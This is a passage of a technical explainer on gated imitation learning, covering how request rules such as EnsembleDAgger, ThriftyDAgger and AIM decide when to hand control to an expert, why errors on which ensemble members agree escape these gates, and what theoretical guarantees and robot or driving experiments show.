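# Confident errors that never trigger a takeover request in gated imitation learning

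## How a gated learner decides to ask, and how an error gets past it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying an expert. The expert may be a human driver, a person steering a robot arm by remote control, or another program that already does the task well. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps observations (such as a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints) to actions. Engineers use imitation learning when showing good behaviour is easier than writing a formula that rewards it.

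In gated imitation learning, a rule called the gate decides at each step whether the policy or the expert controls the machine. Often the learner computes a score for how unreliable the policy is, and the gate sends the expert a takeover request when that score rises above a threshold. Until then, the expert can do other work or supervise several robots at once. An error gets past the gate when the policy is wrong but the score stays low. The gate sends no request, and the machine carries out the wrong action even though an available expert would have acted differently.

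### Behavioural cloning, covariate shift and DAgger

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, records an expert at work and trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each observation. It is vulnerable to covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts. When driving, for example, a small steering error can take a car nearer the kerb than the human driver ever went. The recordings don't show how to get back from there, so the next action is likely to be worse.

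According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy that errs with probability ε in situations taken from the expert's own runs can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a run of T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that a different training loss reduces this figure from T² to T, provided that the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same policy at every step, and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic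 imitator's execution error can be exponentially larger, in the length of the run, than its error on the expert's data, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves.

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), addresses the cause of the drift by collecting training data from the situations the policy itself gets into. It trains a policy on the expert's recordings and lets that policy drive, alone or in a mixture with the expert, while the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the old data, retrains, and repeats. The extra cost over the expert then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error on the collected data and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T.

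DAgger requires the expert to label every step, which is laborious. People also label badly while the policy is driving, because the car does not normally respond to the wheel then, and Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a human cannot drive well without that response. Researchers introduced gates largely to reduce this burden.

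### Who runs the gate

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes methods in which the algorithm queries the expert for labels, methods in which the robot requests help, and methods in which a human takes control unasked. HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tested on a real car, belongs to the last group. A human watches and keeps in mind a permitted set P, the states that look safe. The gate g(x) is 1 when the state x lies outside P and 0 otherwise. When the gate is 1, the human drives until he or she hands control back.

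In this notation, the human acts on the full state x, while the policy receives only an observation o computed from x. A watching human can therefore catch an error whose cause is missing from the policy's input. But someone has to watch the whole time, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly enough.

The alternative is a robot-gated system, in which the learner decides when to request help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, write both gates as functions. The human's criterion depends on the state, the learner's action and the expert's action, while the learner's criterion depends only on the state and its own action. The learner therefore has to guess how its action compares with an expert action it hasn't been given, and the request rules below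 are different ways of making that guess.

### Three request rules

**SafeDAgger**, from Zhang and Cho, predicts the comparison directly. For an observation o, the discrepancy between the policy π and the expert π* is

‖π(o) − π*(o)‖²

and the policy counts as unsafe wherever this exceeds a threshold τ. A separate classifier, the safety policy, learns to predict the verdict without consulting the expert. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, restate the rule compactly: a network f outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a takeover request goes out when f(s) ≥ 0.5.

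The method depends on a good classifier, which Zhang and Cho openly assume. They argue that telling safe from unsafe is easier than driving, since the safety policy might, for instance, learn to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. Such a classifier would be easy to train, but it would miss every error on an empty road. The choice of label also matters, because the discrepancy in their simulated races covers the steering angle but not the brake, so a failure to brake doesn't count as a discrepancy.

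**EnsembleDAgger**, from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trains several copies of the policy and uses their mean action ā. The policy may act only if two conditions hold:

σ² ≤ χ and ‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ

Here σ² is the variance of the copies' actions (the ensemble disagreement), a* is the expert's action, and χ and τ are thresholds. The expert acts unless both conditions hold. Menda and colleagues call the variance condition the doubt rule and the other the discrepancy rule.

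The doubt rule works if familiar situations are safe. Menda and colleagues reason that experts stay away from danger, so a state unlike those in the expert's runs is probably closer to failure. They also assume that the expert mostly does each thing one way. On a simulated pendulum, the doubt rule let the policy act near labelled states, as intended. The discrepancy rule alone also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where policy and expert happened to agree. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule alone produced a trained policy that performed better for the same loss in joint performance.

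They concede, however, that in sufficiently familiar states the doubt rule permits an arbitrarily large deviation from the expert. The discrepancy rule catches such deviations, but it requires the expert to supply an action at every time step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes. This is acceptable in training when the expert is a program. Once the expert stops supplying actions, only the doubt rule is left.

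**ThriftyDAgger**, from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, sends a request when either of two signals is high:

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β, with Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Novelty is again ensemble disagreement, averaged over the components of the action. Q is a learned estimate of the probability, discounted for delay, that the policy will reach the goal after taking action a in state s. Hoque and colleagues added this risk signal because novelty does not detect bottlenecks, which are familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth.

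The rule assumes that the novelty signal catches whatever is unfamiliar and that Q is accurate for the rest. Its designers trust the risk estimate only near states on which it has been trained. The supervisor sets a budget, say requests at 1 per cent of steps, and the thresholds δ and β become the values that the top 1 per cent of earlier readings exceed. The budget reflects how often the expert will tolerate an interruption and does not depend on how often the policy is wrong.

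Once the expert is in control, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger both compare the expert's actual action with the policy's, and return control to the policy only when the gap is small. They can't make this comparison while the policy is in control, because there is no expert action to compare, so it can't expose an error that doesn't trigger a request.

Some newer gates use signals from outside the policy. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model estimates task progress from camera images and a written instruction. The system requests a takeover when the estimate drops sharply over a short window or fails to rise over a longer one. Dropping a cup can therefore trigger a request even when the policy's own uncertainty is low. However, the gate can detect an error only after progress has been lost or has stalled, so the request tends to come after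 the damage is done.

### Four combinations

At any step the policy's action is right or wrong by the expert's standard, and the signal lies above the threshold or below it.

| | Signal low: the policy acts | Signal high: the expert takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **Action right** | Justified silence | Needless request |
| **Action wrong** | **Confident error** | Useful request |

A confident error is a step at which the learner takes an action that is wrong by the expert's standard while its signal stays below the threshold. "Confident" refers only to the signal being below the threshold, so a policy with no inner sense of certainty can still make a confident error.

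Cai and colleagues plot both kinds of mismatch from a driving simulator, using EnsembleDAgger's variance signal. In one case, the car in front swerves right and the human supervisor judges that an intervention is needed, but the variance does not predict the safety violation. In the other, the policy is taking a curve competently, but the variance triggers a request for help.

The number of confident errors depends on what counts as an error. With continuous actions, the policy almost never matches the expert exactly, so someone has to set a tolerance, and no single tolerance suits every moment. A gripper moving through free space can stray far without harm, as the ThriftyDAgger paper points out, but the same deviation during a grasp ruins the grasp.

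Experimenters often avoid the problem by scoring whole runs. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) cross-tabulates whether the robot signalled high uncertainty during an episode with whether it completed the task unaided. Such a table is easier to fill in but measures something slightly different, because a run can succeed despite several confident errors, and a request that comes long after the decisive mistake still counts as a detection.

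### An example with three steering angles

In a hypothetical example, an ensemble of three policies steers a car on a scale from −1 to 1, the scale Zhang and Cho use. The policies output 0.30, 0.31 and 0.29, while the expert would steer −0.20, in the opposite direction. The mean output is 0.30, so the error is 0.5. The variance is (0² + 0.01² + 0.01²)/3, or about 0.00007. If the threshold is 0.01, the variance would have to be about 150 times larger to trigger a takeover request, so the learner makes no request and the car turns the wrong way.

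If the members instead propose 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, their mean is about 0.07 and their variance about 0.042, four times the threshold, so the expert takes over. Yet this mean is off by 0.27, roughly half the error when the three members agreed, and one member was right.

For any ensemble, the members' average squared error equals their variance plus the squared error of their mean. For the scattered trio that is 0.113 = 0.042 + 0.071, so disagreement accounts for about 37 per cent of the error. For the united trio it is 0.25007 = 0.00007 + 0.25, and disagreement accounts for less than 0.03 per cent. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the prediction loss of language models in a corresponding way and calls the two parts visible and invisible.

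The other rules would not necessarily catch the error when all three policies agree on it. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule would catch it if the expert were supplying actions and τ were below 0.25. SafeDAgger would catch it if the classifier had learned to predict a discrepancy in this situation, and ThriftyDAgger would if Q assigned the wrong turn a low probability of success. Three separately trained policies can agree on 0.30 because each has learned the same misleading cue (causal confusion), or more generally because they share a blind spot.

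### What disagreement is meant to measure

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, including too little data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the first with a coin toss and the second with a question about Swahili. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and further study will not help. Someone who does not know whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be equally unsure, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

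Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble's members make nearly the same prediction where training data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data are sparse. The usual formula splits the total variance of a prediction into the average noise variance that the members predict and the variance of their mean predictions, and treats the second term as the epistemic part. This term is the useful one for a gate because an expert can provide new information by taking over on a road the policy has never encountered, while a takeover where the expert's own steering is noisy just adds more noisy examples.

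Disagreement can also rise for other reasons. Lee and colleagues give the example of a robot that can pass a circular obstacle on either side. The demonstrations contain both routes and each policy commits to one, so the variance rises sharply where the routes split, even though the situation is familiar and either choice is fine. This produces needless requests. EnsembleDAgger's assumption that the expert has only one way of doing things excludes this case.

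Low disagreement is harder to interpret. When ensemble members are trained on the same data and differ only in their random starting points, their disagreement measures how much the answer depends on chance in training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that this appears to be the larger part of epistemic uncertainty (the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove), which would explain why ensembles do well in practice. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, object that the measure leaves out systematic error altogether. In their one-dimensional test problem, an ensemble missed the true curve over a whole region, yet its epistemic estimate stayed low there. They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds. A variance gate, however, leaves the policy in control whenever the estimate is low.

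## What theory says a gate can guarantee

The steering example relied on a formula that links an ensemble's disagreement to its squared error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived the formula for neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but it holds for any kind of model.

### The error-disagreement identity

Suppose the members of an ensemble output v₁, …, v_N for some input. Let V be their mean and f the correct output, here the expert's action. Each member's deviation from f has two parts:

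vᵢ − f = (vᵢ − V) + (V − f)

Squaring both sides gives

(vᵢ − f)² = (vᵢ − V)² + 2(vᵢ − V)(V − f) + (V − f)²

Now average over the members. The deviations vᵢ − V sum to zero because V is the mean, so the middle term vanishes. Rearranging what is left gives

(V − f)² = average of (vᵢ − f)² − average of (vᵢ − V)²

The ensemble's error equals its members' average error minus their disagreement. Because the disagreement term does not contain f, a gate can compute it without querying the expert, but the term also carries no information about the value of f.

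In the steering example, the three policies agreed on about 0.30 while the expert would have steered −0.20. If the expert would instead have steered 0.30, the ensemble's squared error would fall from 0.25 to zero, but the disagreement would stay the same because the policies' outputs would not change. No threshold on disagreement can separate these two cases. The same holds for any error that all members share, since adding a constant to every output shifts the mean without changing the spread.

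The identity does guarantee that members who disagree strongly are wrong on average, even if their mean is right. The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that low disagreement does not guarantee low error, since the members of a strongly biased ensemble implement similar functions and so agree even on inputs outside the training set.

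In practice, disagreement often shows where the errors are. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to approximate a square wave, and for each new training example they chose, from 800 random candidates, the input on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble had a clearly lower error than one trained on random examples. Gates rely on this correlation between disagreement and error, which depends on the problem and on how the members were trained.

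### An obstacle with a way round on either side

Sometimes training itself produces the shared error. In a hypothetical example, a robot drives towards a post. Half of the demonstrations pass it on the left (action −1) and half on the right (+1), while action 0 means driving straight into it. A policy that outputs a single number m and trains on squared error has an average loss of

½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1

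The loss is smallest at m = 0, where the robot hits the post. The loss there is 1, compared with 2 for passing correctly on either side, so training pushes every member towards an action that no demonstrator took. With enough data, the members all output about 0, their disagreement is close to zero, and the robot hits the post without requesting a takeover.

More demonstrations make the gate less likely to open. If each member trains on its own random resample of n demonstrations, the outputs scatter around 0 with a variance of about 1/n. With a variance threshold of 0.01, the gate tends to open only when there are fewer than 100 demonstrations. If the members share demonstrations and differ only in their random initializations, they all fit the same average and may agree from the outset.

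In the circular-obstacle example that Lee and colleagues gave, each policy followed a single route, which produced high disagreement and a needless request. The same demonstrations can therefore produce a needless request or a confident error, depending on whether the policy can represent two separate routes or has to average them. A member that also predicted the noise in the expert's actions would output a variance of 1 at the post, which is a strong warning. However, the usual formula counts this variance as aleatoric uncertainty, so a gate based only on disagreement does not respond to it. The gate might still open in time closer to the post, where no demonstrator has been, if the members disagree there and the robot still has room to turn.

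### Why the missing label stays missing

DAgger is supposed to repair such errors by retraining, but its uTε guarantee relies on expert labels for the states that the learner itself visits. A gated learner usually gets labels only where the gate opens. Its error rate over the states it visits splits accordingly:

error rate = P(open) × error rate when open + P(closed) × error rate when closed

Here "error" means the policy's error, whether or not the expert takes over. New labels reduce the first term. The second term covers the steps where the policy is in control, and new labels can reduce it only if the policy generalises correctly from other states.

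If every ensemble member proposes the same wrong turn at a junction, disagreement is low, so the gate stays closed and the expert supplies no action. Retraining then fits the old data plus labels from elsewhere, and if none of those labels contradicts the wrong turn, the members will agree on it again. The wrong turn may eventually take the car onto the verge, where the members disagree and the expert takes over. The dataset then gains an example of how to get off the verge but still lacks the right action at the junction.

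*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a similar trap in route planning. An agent can reach its goal by three routes, and it observes the cost of a road segment only by travelling along it. After one trip on the middle route, it fits a cost formula that matches everything it has seen. The formula predicts costs of 14, 13 and 14 for the top, middle and bottom routes. The prediction for the middle route is correct, so further trips along it never contradict the formula. The top route costs only 12, but the agent never tries it.

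The loop occurs only when the gate controls the labels as well as the actions. EnsembleDAgger avoids the loop during training because its expert supplies an action label at every step, and a human who watches and intervenes unasked can also break the loop. Without a source of labels like these, DAgger's theorem no longer applies to the learner.

### How much disagreement a guarantee needs

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) proves a bound that explicitly includes ensemble disagreement. Its method, DRIL, has no gate. DRIL trains an ensemble on the expert's demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, with a penalty wherever the ensemble members disagree. The policy learns to return to states the expert visited, without further labels.

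The bound depends on a set of states U, which one can think of as the demonstrated region, and on three quantities:

- α(U) compares how often a policy visits a state in U with how often the expert does, and takes the largest such ratio over all states in U and all policies in the class.
- β(U) is the smallest variance that the ensemble shows for any action at any state outside U.
- κ is the smallest value of α(U)/β(U) over all possible choices of U.

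If the policy class contains the expert's policy and training comes within ε of the best achievable loss, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + 3uκεT

where J is the cost of a run and u and T mean the same as in DAgger's bound.

Inside U, the policy's error is at most α(U) times its error on the expert's own data. In their proof, Brantley and colleagues count every step outside U as a mistake. Each of these steps adds at least β(U) to the policy's total disagreement cost, so a policy with a low total can't spend much time outside U.

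The paper calculates κ for a problem with three states, one of which the expert never visits. In that state, the members' action probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. Since α is 1, κ is about 12.

Now suppose that the members are more alike, and that their probabilities in the unvisited state span an interval of width w. The variance is then w²/12 and κ is 12/w². With u = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound changes as follows:

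| Width w | Minimum variance β | κ | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 12 | 0.036T |
| 0.1 | 0.00083 | 1,200 | 3.6T |
| 0.01 | 0.0000083 | 120,000 | 360T |

Each step costs at most 1, so the extra cost cannot exceed T, and the bounds in the last two rows guarantee nothing. As w approaches zero, κ grows without limit. A single state can cause this, because β is a minimum. Redrawing U to include that state doesn't help, because the expert never visits it, which makes α infinite.

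An infinite upper bound does not prove that the policy will fail. On six Atari games, DRIL often matched the expert with a small number of demonstrations, which suggests that the ensemble members disagreed enough for the method to work. But β also matters for gates, because a variance threshold below β(U) opens the gate everywhere outside U. If β(U) is zero, no positive threshold does so.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

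Some learners do come with a proof that they make no confident errors, even though they receive labels only when they ask. In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework of Li and colleagues, an adversary picks a series of inputs. For each one, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", and it sees the true output only in the latter case. The rules are strict:

- Every prediction must be within ε of the truth. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
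- The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound.
- The true function must belong to a hypothesis class H that the learner knows in advance.

The simplest KWIK algorithm works for a finite hypothesis class H and noise-free labels. It keeps a list of all hypotheses that fit the labels so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, it predicts that output. Otherwise, it requests a label. Each requested label rules out at least one hypothesis, so it requests at most |H| − 1 labels. Labels never rule out the true function, so every prediction it makes is correct.

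Li and colleagues illustrate this with the regular patrons of a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the algorithm asks at most 89 times, although there are 1,024 possible groups.

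A variance gate also relies on agreement, but only among a handful of trained policies. Three policies can agree on a steering value of 0.30 while many others that fit the demonstrations equally well would steer −0.20. The KWIK algorithm would find those other policies and query the expert.

This caution can require a very large number of examples. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a class in which exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs has the answer "yes". A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" every time and be wrong about only one input. A KWIK learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples to determine which input that is, which for n = 20 is over a million.

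Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, apply a similar idea to imitation learning with an expert whose answers are noisy. Their learner computes the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of its best and second-best actions. It also computes Δ, the largest distance between its own scores for the current input and those of any model in the class that stays close to its predictions on the inputs it has queried. It asks when

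margin ≤ 2γΔ

where γ limits how quickly the probabilities change with the scores. With high probability the expert's true model is among those that Δ takes into account, so when the margin is larger than 2γΔ, switching to the true model could not change which action comes out on top.

This rule would also handle the post. If left and right are separate actions with probability ½ each, the margin is about zero, so the learner keeps querying. Sekhari and colleagues accept these repeated queries, and their upper bound on the number of queries includes a term for the steps at which the expert is nearly undecided. On a simulated cart-pole balancing task, their learner performed as well as ones that query passively, with far fewer queries.

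### Acting with the lowest credible probability

Most guarantees in imitation learning assume that the environment restarts after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption and consider a single run in which a mistake may be permanent. Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the expert, gives each one a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the expert acts. At each step it does the following:

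1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked as high or higher.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top models assigns to it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to call the expert.

Suppose one of two top models assigns probability 0.9 to the expert turning left and 0.1 to turning right, while the other assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The lower values, 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right, add up to 0.3, so the imitator acts on its own with probability 0.3 and calls the expert with probability 0.7. If the models agreed exactly, it would never call the expert.

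As long as the expert's true model is among the top models, the imitator is no more likely to take an action on its own than the expert would be, so it never takes an action that the expert would never take. At the post it would go left or right, because a model that fits the demonstrations gives no probability to driving straight on. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the top models for the entire run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this at least 99 per cent. They also prove that requests become rarer over time, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the expert in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

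One test of the method used a toy problem in which the expert chooses restaurants for three fussy clients and the imitator considers about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator called the expert about 487 times on average, and no client ever left. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed request probabilities, but for this problem the limit is above 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The proof that requests die down therefore gives no useful estimate of how many to expect.

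### Making the remaining errors cheap

Another approach allows the learner to make some errors without asking, but limits the harm they can do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can query a mentor (the expert). At each step the agent's action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The aim is for the agent to match the mentor's chance while the rate at which it asks falls to zero.

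A general safety guarantee is provably impossible if the agent rarely asks for help. If the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps T, then in the worst case the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's approaches 1. The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many sections. Each section has its own safe action, which the agent can't infer from any other section. There are more sections than requests, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

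Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the risks accumulate. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests, and the risk of a wrong guess rises by 1 per unit of distance from a section's edge. An agent that guesses wrongly in half of the remaining 9,000 sections makes about 450,000 errors, each with an average risk of 0.000025. Its chance of getting through all the steps safely is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 1.

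Plaut and colleagues avoid this result with two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with limited VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which are standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of actions a class can reproduce. With VC dimension, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in one place. The second assumption, local generalisation, is that copying in the present situation x what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, compared with taking the mentor's action in x.

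The algorithm queries the mentor at random steps, regardless of how familiar the input looks, and gives less weight to policies that contradict the mentor's answers. This limits how often it is wrong. To limit how much harm each error can do, it also queries whenever the current situation is too far from every stored example of the mentor taking the action the algorithm is about to take.

Unlike ensemble disagreement, the distance rule compares the proposed action with what the mentor has done. If no mentor has ever driven straight at a post, an algorithm that proposes doing so has no stored example and has to query the mentor, however many policies agree. The random queries also interrupt the missing-label loop by supplying labels at steps where the agent would otherwise have acted alone.

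The number of queries rises steeply with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it grows over T steps as T raised to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2). For a million steps, that is about 100,000 queries in one dimension and 720,000 in ten. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions unless an encoder reduces it to a few relevant ones.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to environments in which actions determine the next states, some mistakes are permanent, and the agent must also earn a high reward. Without a mentor this would be hopeless, because the agent couldn't tell whether an untried action would lead to lasting success or lasting ruin. With a mentor, the average shortfall in reward and the rate of queries both approach zero.

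The extension still requires a measure of distance that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based only on the difference in size will wrongly class the two spots as similar. The agent doesn't have to know L or the full encoding, but it must recognise unfamiliar states, which Plaut and colleagues call "far from trivial".

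### When the true expert is not among the hypotheses

All of these guarantees assume that the learner's set of hypotheses contains the expert's policy. This assumption can fail in the bar example, say with three patrons called Ann, Bob and Carl. The learner considers every pair of one instigator and one peacemaker, but Ann and Carl both start fights and Bob calms them both, so none of its hypotheses is correct.

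Ann comes in alone. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner requests a label and finds out that there is a fight. Only two hypotheses remain, and both have Ann as the instigator. Next, Carl comes in alone. Both remaining hypotheses predict peace, so the learner predicts peace without requesting a label, but a fight breaks out. This is a confident error after a single request. Without a label, the learner can't rule out either hypothesis, so it will make the same error every time Carl comes in alone.

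Li and colleagues' algorithm can detect that the truth is outside its hypothesis class if no hypothesis survives. With yes-or-no outputs and noise-free labels, at least one always survives, because the algorithm asks only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, and either answer matches some of them. The limit on requests required by the KWIK definition still holds, so the learner eventually stops asking, whether or not its predictions are right.

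Li and colleagues left open the case where the true function lies outside the class. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) later relaxed the definition to allow a class that only approximates the true function. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee weakens gradually as the true model's prior weight w falls. The probability 1 − α/w is useful only while w is well above α, and a model missing from the list has a weight of zero. The top models might then all give a high probability to an action the expert would never take, and the imitator would take it without calling the expert. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real demonstrator. They think it plausible that a close approximation would keep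 bad events unlikely, but have not proved it.

If the best policy in its class differs from the mentor's at 1 per cent of steps, Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm keeps part of its protection. The distance rule still limits the loss from each error, because that limit depends on local generalisation and not on the policy class. But the number of errors grows in proportion to T, the length of the run. In one dimension each error can cause a loss of up to L × T^(−2/3), so the limit on the total loss includes a term of 0.01 × L × T^(1/3), which rises with T when it should fall to zero. The random queries still reveal these errors, so an engineer could see that the error rate had stopped falling. Occasional labels of this kind can also support guarantees about how many errors a threshold lets through.

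DAgger's guarantee doesn't require the expert's policy to be in the learner's policy class. If the class is too limited, ε stays high, and the expert's labels on the states the learner visits show it. A gate that collects labels only when it opens saves the expert work but also removes this evidence that the class is too limited.

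## Experiments in which gated learners did not ask

Experiments with robot arms and a simulated car show how working gates behave when an ensemble's members mostly agree on an action but the expert would act differently.

### The swerving car

Cai and colleagues give a driving example from the MetaDrive simulator, in which the gate sends a takeover request when the variance among an ensemble of five policies exceeds 0.001. When the car in front swerved, the variance did not indicate danger. The policies' input includes a simulated laser scan of vehicles within 50 metres, so the car in front was not hidden from them.

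This single case is weak evidence. Cai and colleagues picked two trajectories to motivate their own method, one from a novice policy and one from a proficient policy, and smoothed the plotted curves over 20 steps. A one-step spike of 19 times the threshold could stay below the threshold in such an average, although it would open a gate that uses the raw variance. The paper also reports no experiments with real people. In its main comparisons, a neural network trained for 20 million steps takes the human's role.

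Because that expert is a program, Cai and colleagues could compute its action at every step, including steps at which the policy was driving. They looked at safety-critical states, in which the expert brakes or turns hard, and measured how often the policy's action deviated from the expert's. The deviation rate fell more slowly with EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with their own method. They conclude that fixed uncertainty thresholds produce too few requests when safety is at risk. The measurement supports this only indirectly, because it includes deviations that occurred while the gate was open. Counting only those that occurred while it was closed would have given the number of confident errors.

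The expert drove for 55 per cent of EnsembleDAgger's training steps, so a learner can hand over control more than half the time and still miss a moment when it needs help.

### A request rule trained on corrections

The alternative that Cai and colleagues propose, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), trains a function Q(s, a) to predict whether the expert would intervene if the policy took action a in state s. The first part of its loss uses only states for which the expert has supplied an action:

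average of (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + average of f × (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²

Here a_h is the expert's action and a_r is the policy's. The factor f is 1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance, and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes Q towards −1 for the expert's action and towards +1 for a policy action that differs too much from it.

Suppose the expert has steered −0.20 at a junction where every member of an ensemble still steers 0.30. A variance gate would not request a takeover, since the members agree, but AIM would learn a value near +1 for steering 0.30 there and request one. Once the policy has learned to steer −0.20, f becomes 0 and the value of its action falls towards −1, so AIM stops requesting takeovers at that junction.

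AIM sends a request when Q exceeds a threshold β, which is set so that 5 per cent of the readings on states from the policy's own driving lie above it. The second part of the loss extends Q to steps at which the expert supplied no action:

(Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′))²

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′, and γ is 0.99. If Q is 1 at a state where the expert had to correct the policy, this term pulls Q towards 0.99 one step earlier and towards about 0.90 ten steps earlier. AIM can therefore request help before the policy reaches the place where it went wrong last time.

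Each robot-gated method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time. Cai and colleagues then tested the trained policies alone on roads they had not seen:

| Method | Share of training steps driven by the expert | Success rate when driving alone |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| AIM | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| The expert itself | – | 0.84 |

The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is the most informative because both methods used nearly the same amount of expert data and called on the expert at a similar rate. The difference in success therefore probably depends more on where each method asked for help than on how often.

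AIM has much less information about states in which no expert has corrected the policy. Suppose the policy takes a wrong exit and drives along an empty road until the run ends. Nothing in the loss marks the exit as wrong, because the first term needs an expert action and the second only links each state to the next. If the expert had taken over somewhere after the exit, the high value there would spread back to the exit. Without a takeover, Q's value at the exit is whatever the network extrapolates from other states. If that value is low, AIM does not ask for help and so does not get the expert label that could raise it, which is the missing-label loop.

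Without this second term, AIM's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as for the two uncertainty-based methods. AIM also depends on a warm-up of two runs in which the expert watches throughout and steps in unasked. Cai and colleagues gave the other methods the same warm-up, but in AIM these corrections also serve as the first examples from which Q learns.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) also uses past interventions to train a request rule. The robot learns to alert its supervisor when an intervention is likely to be useful, based on how much earlier interventions helped and how much progress it made by itself. Records of unaided progress can show that a robot was stuck even if nobody stepped in, but they are less useful when the robot makes steady progress towards the wrong place.

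### When the expert changes the goal

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, created errors of this last kind on purpose. A simulated robot arm carries a cup to where the expert wants it. The policy's input is the arm's position and gripper state over the last three time steps, but not the goal. The policy first learns from ten demonstrations that all end at the same goal. It then runs for 15 episodes of two attempts each and is retrained after every episode. From episode 5 on, the expert wants the cup somewhere else.

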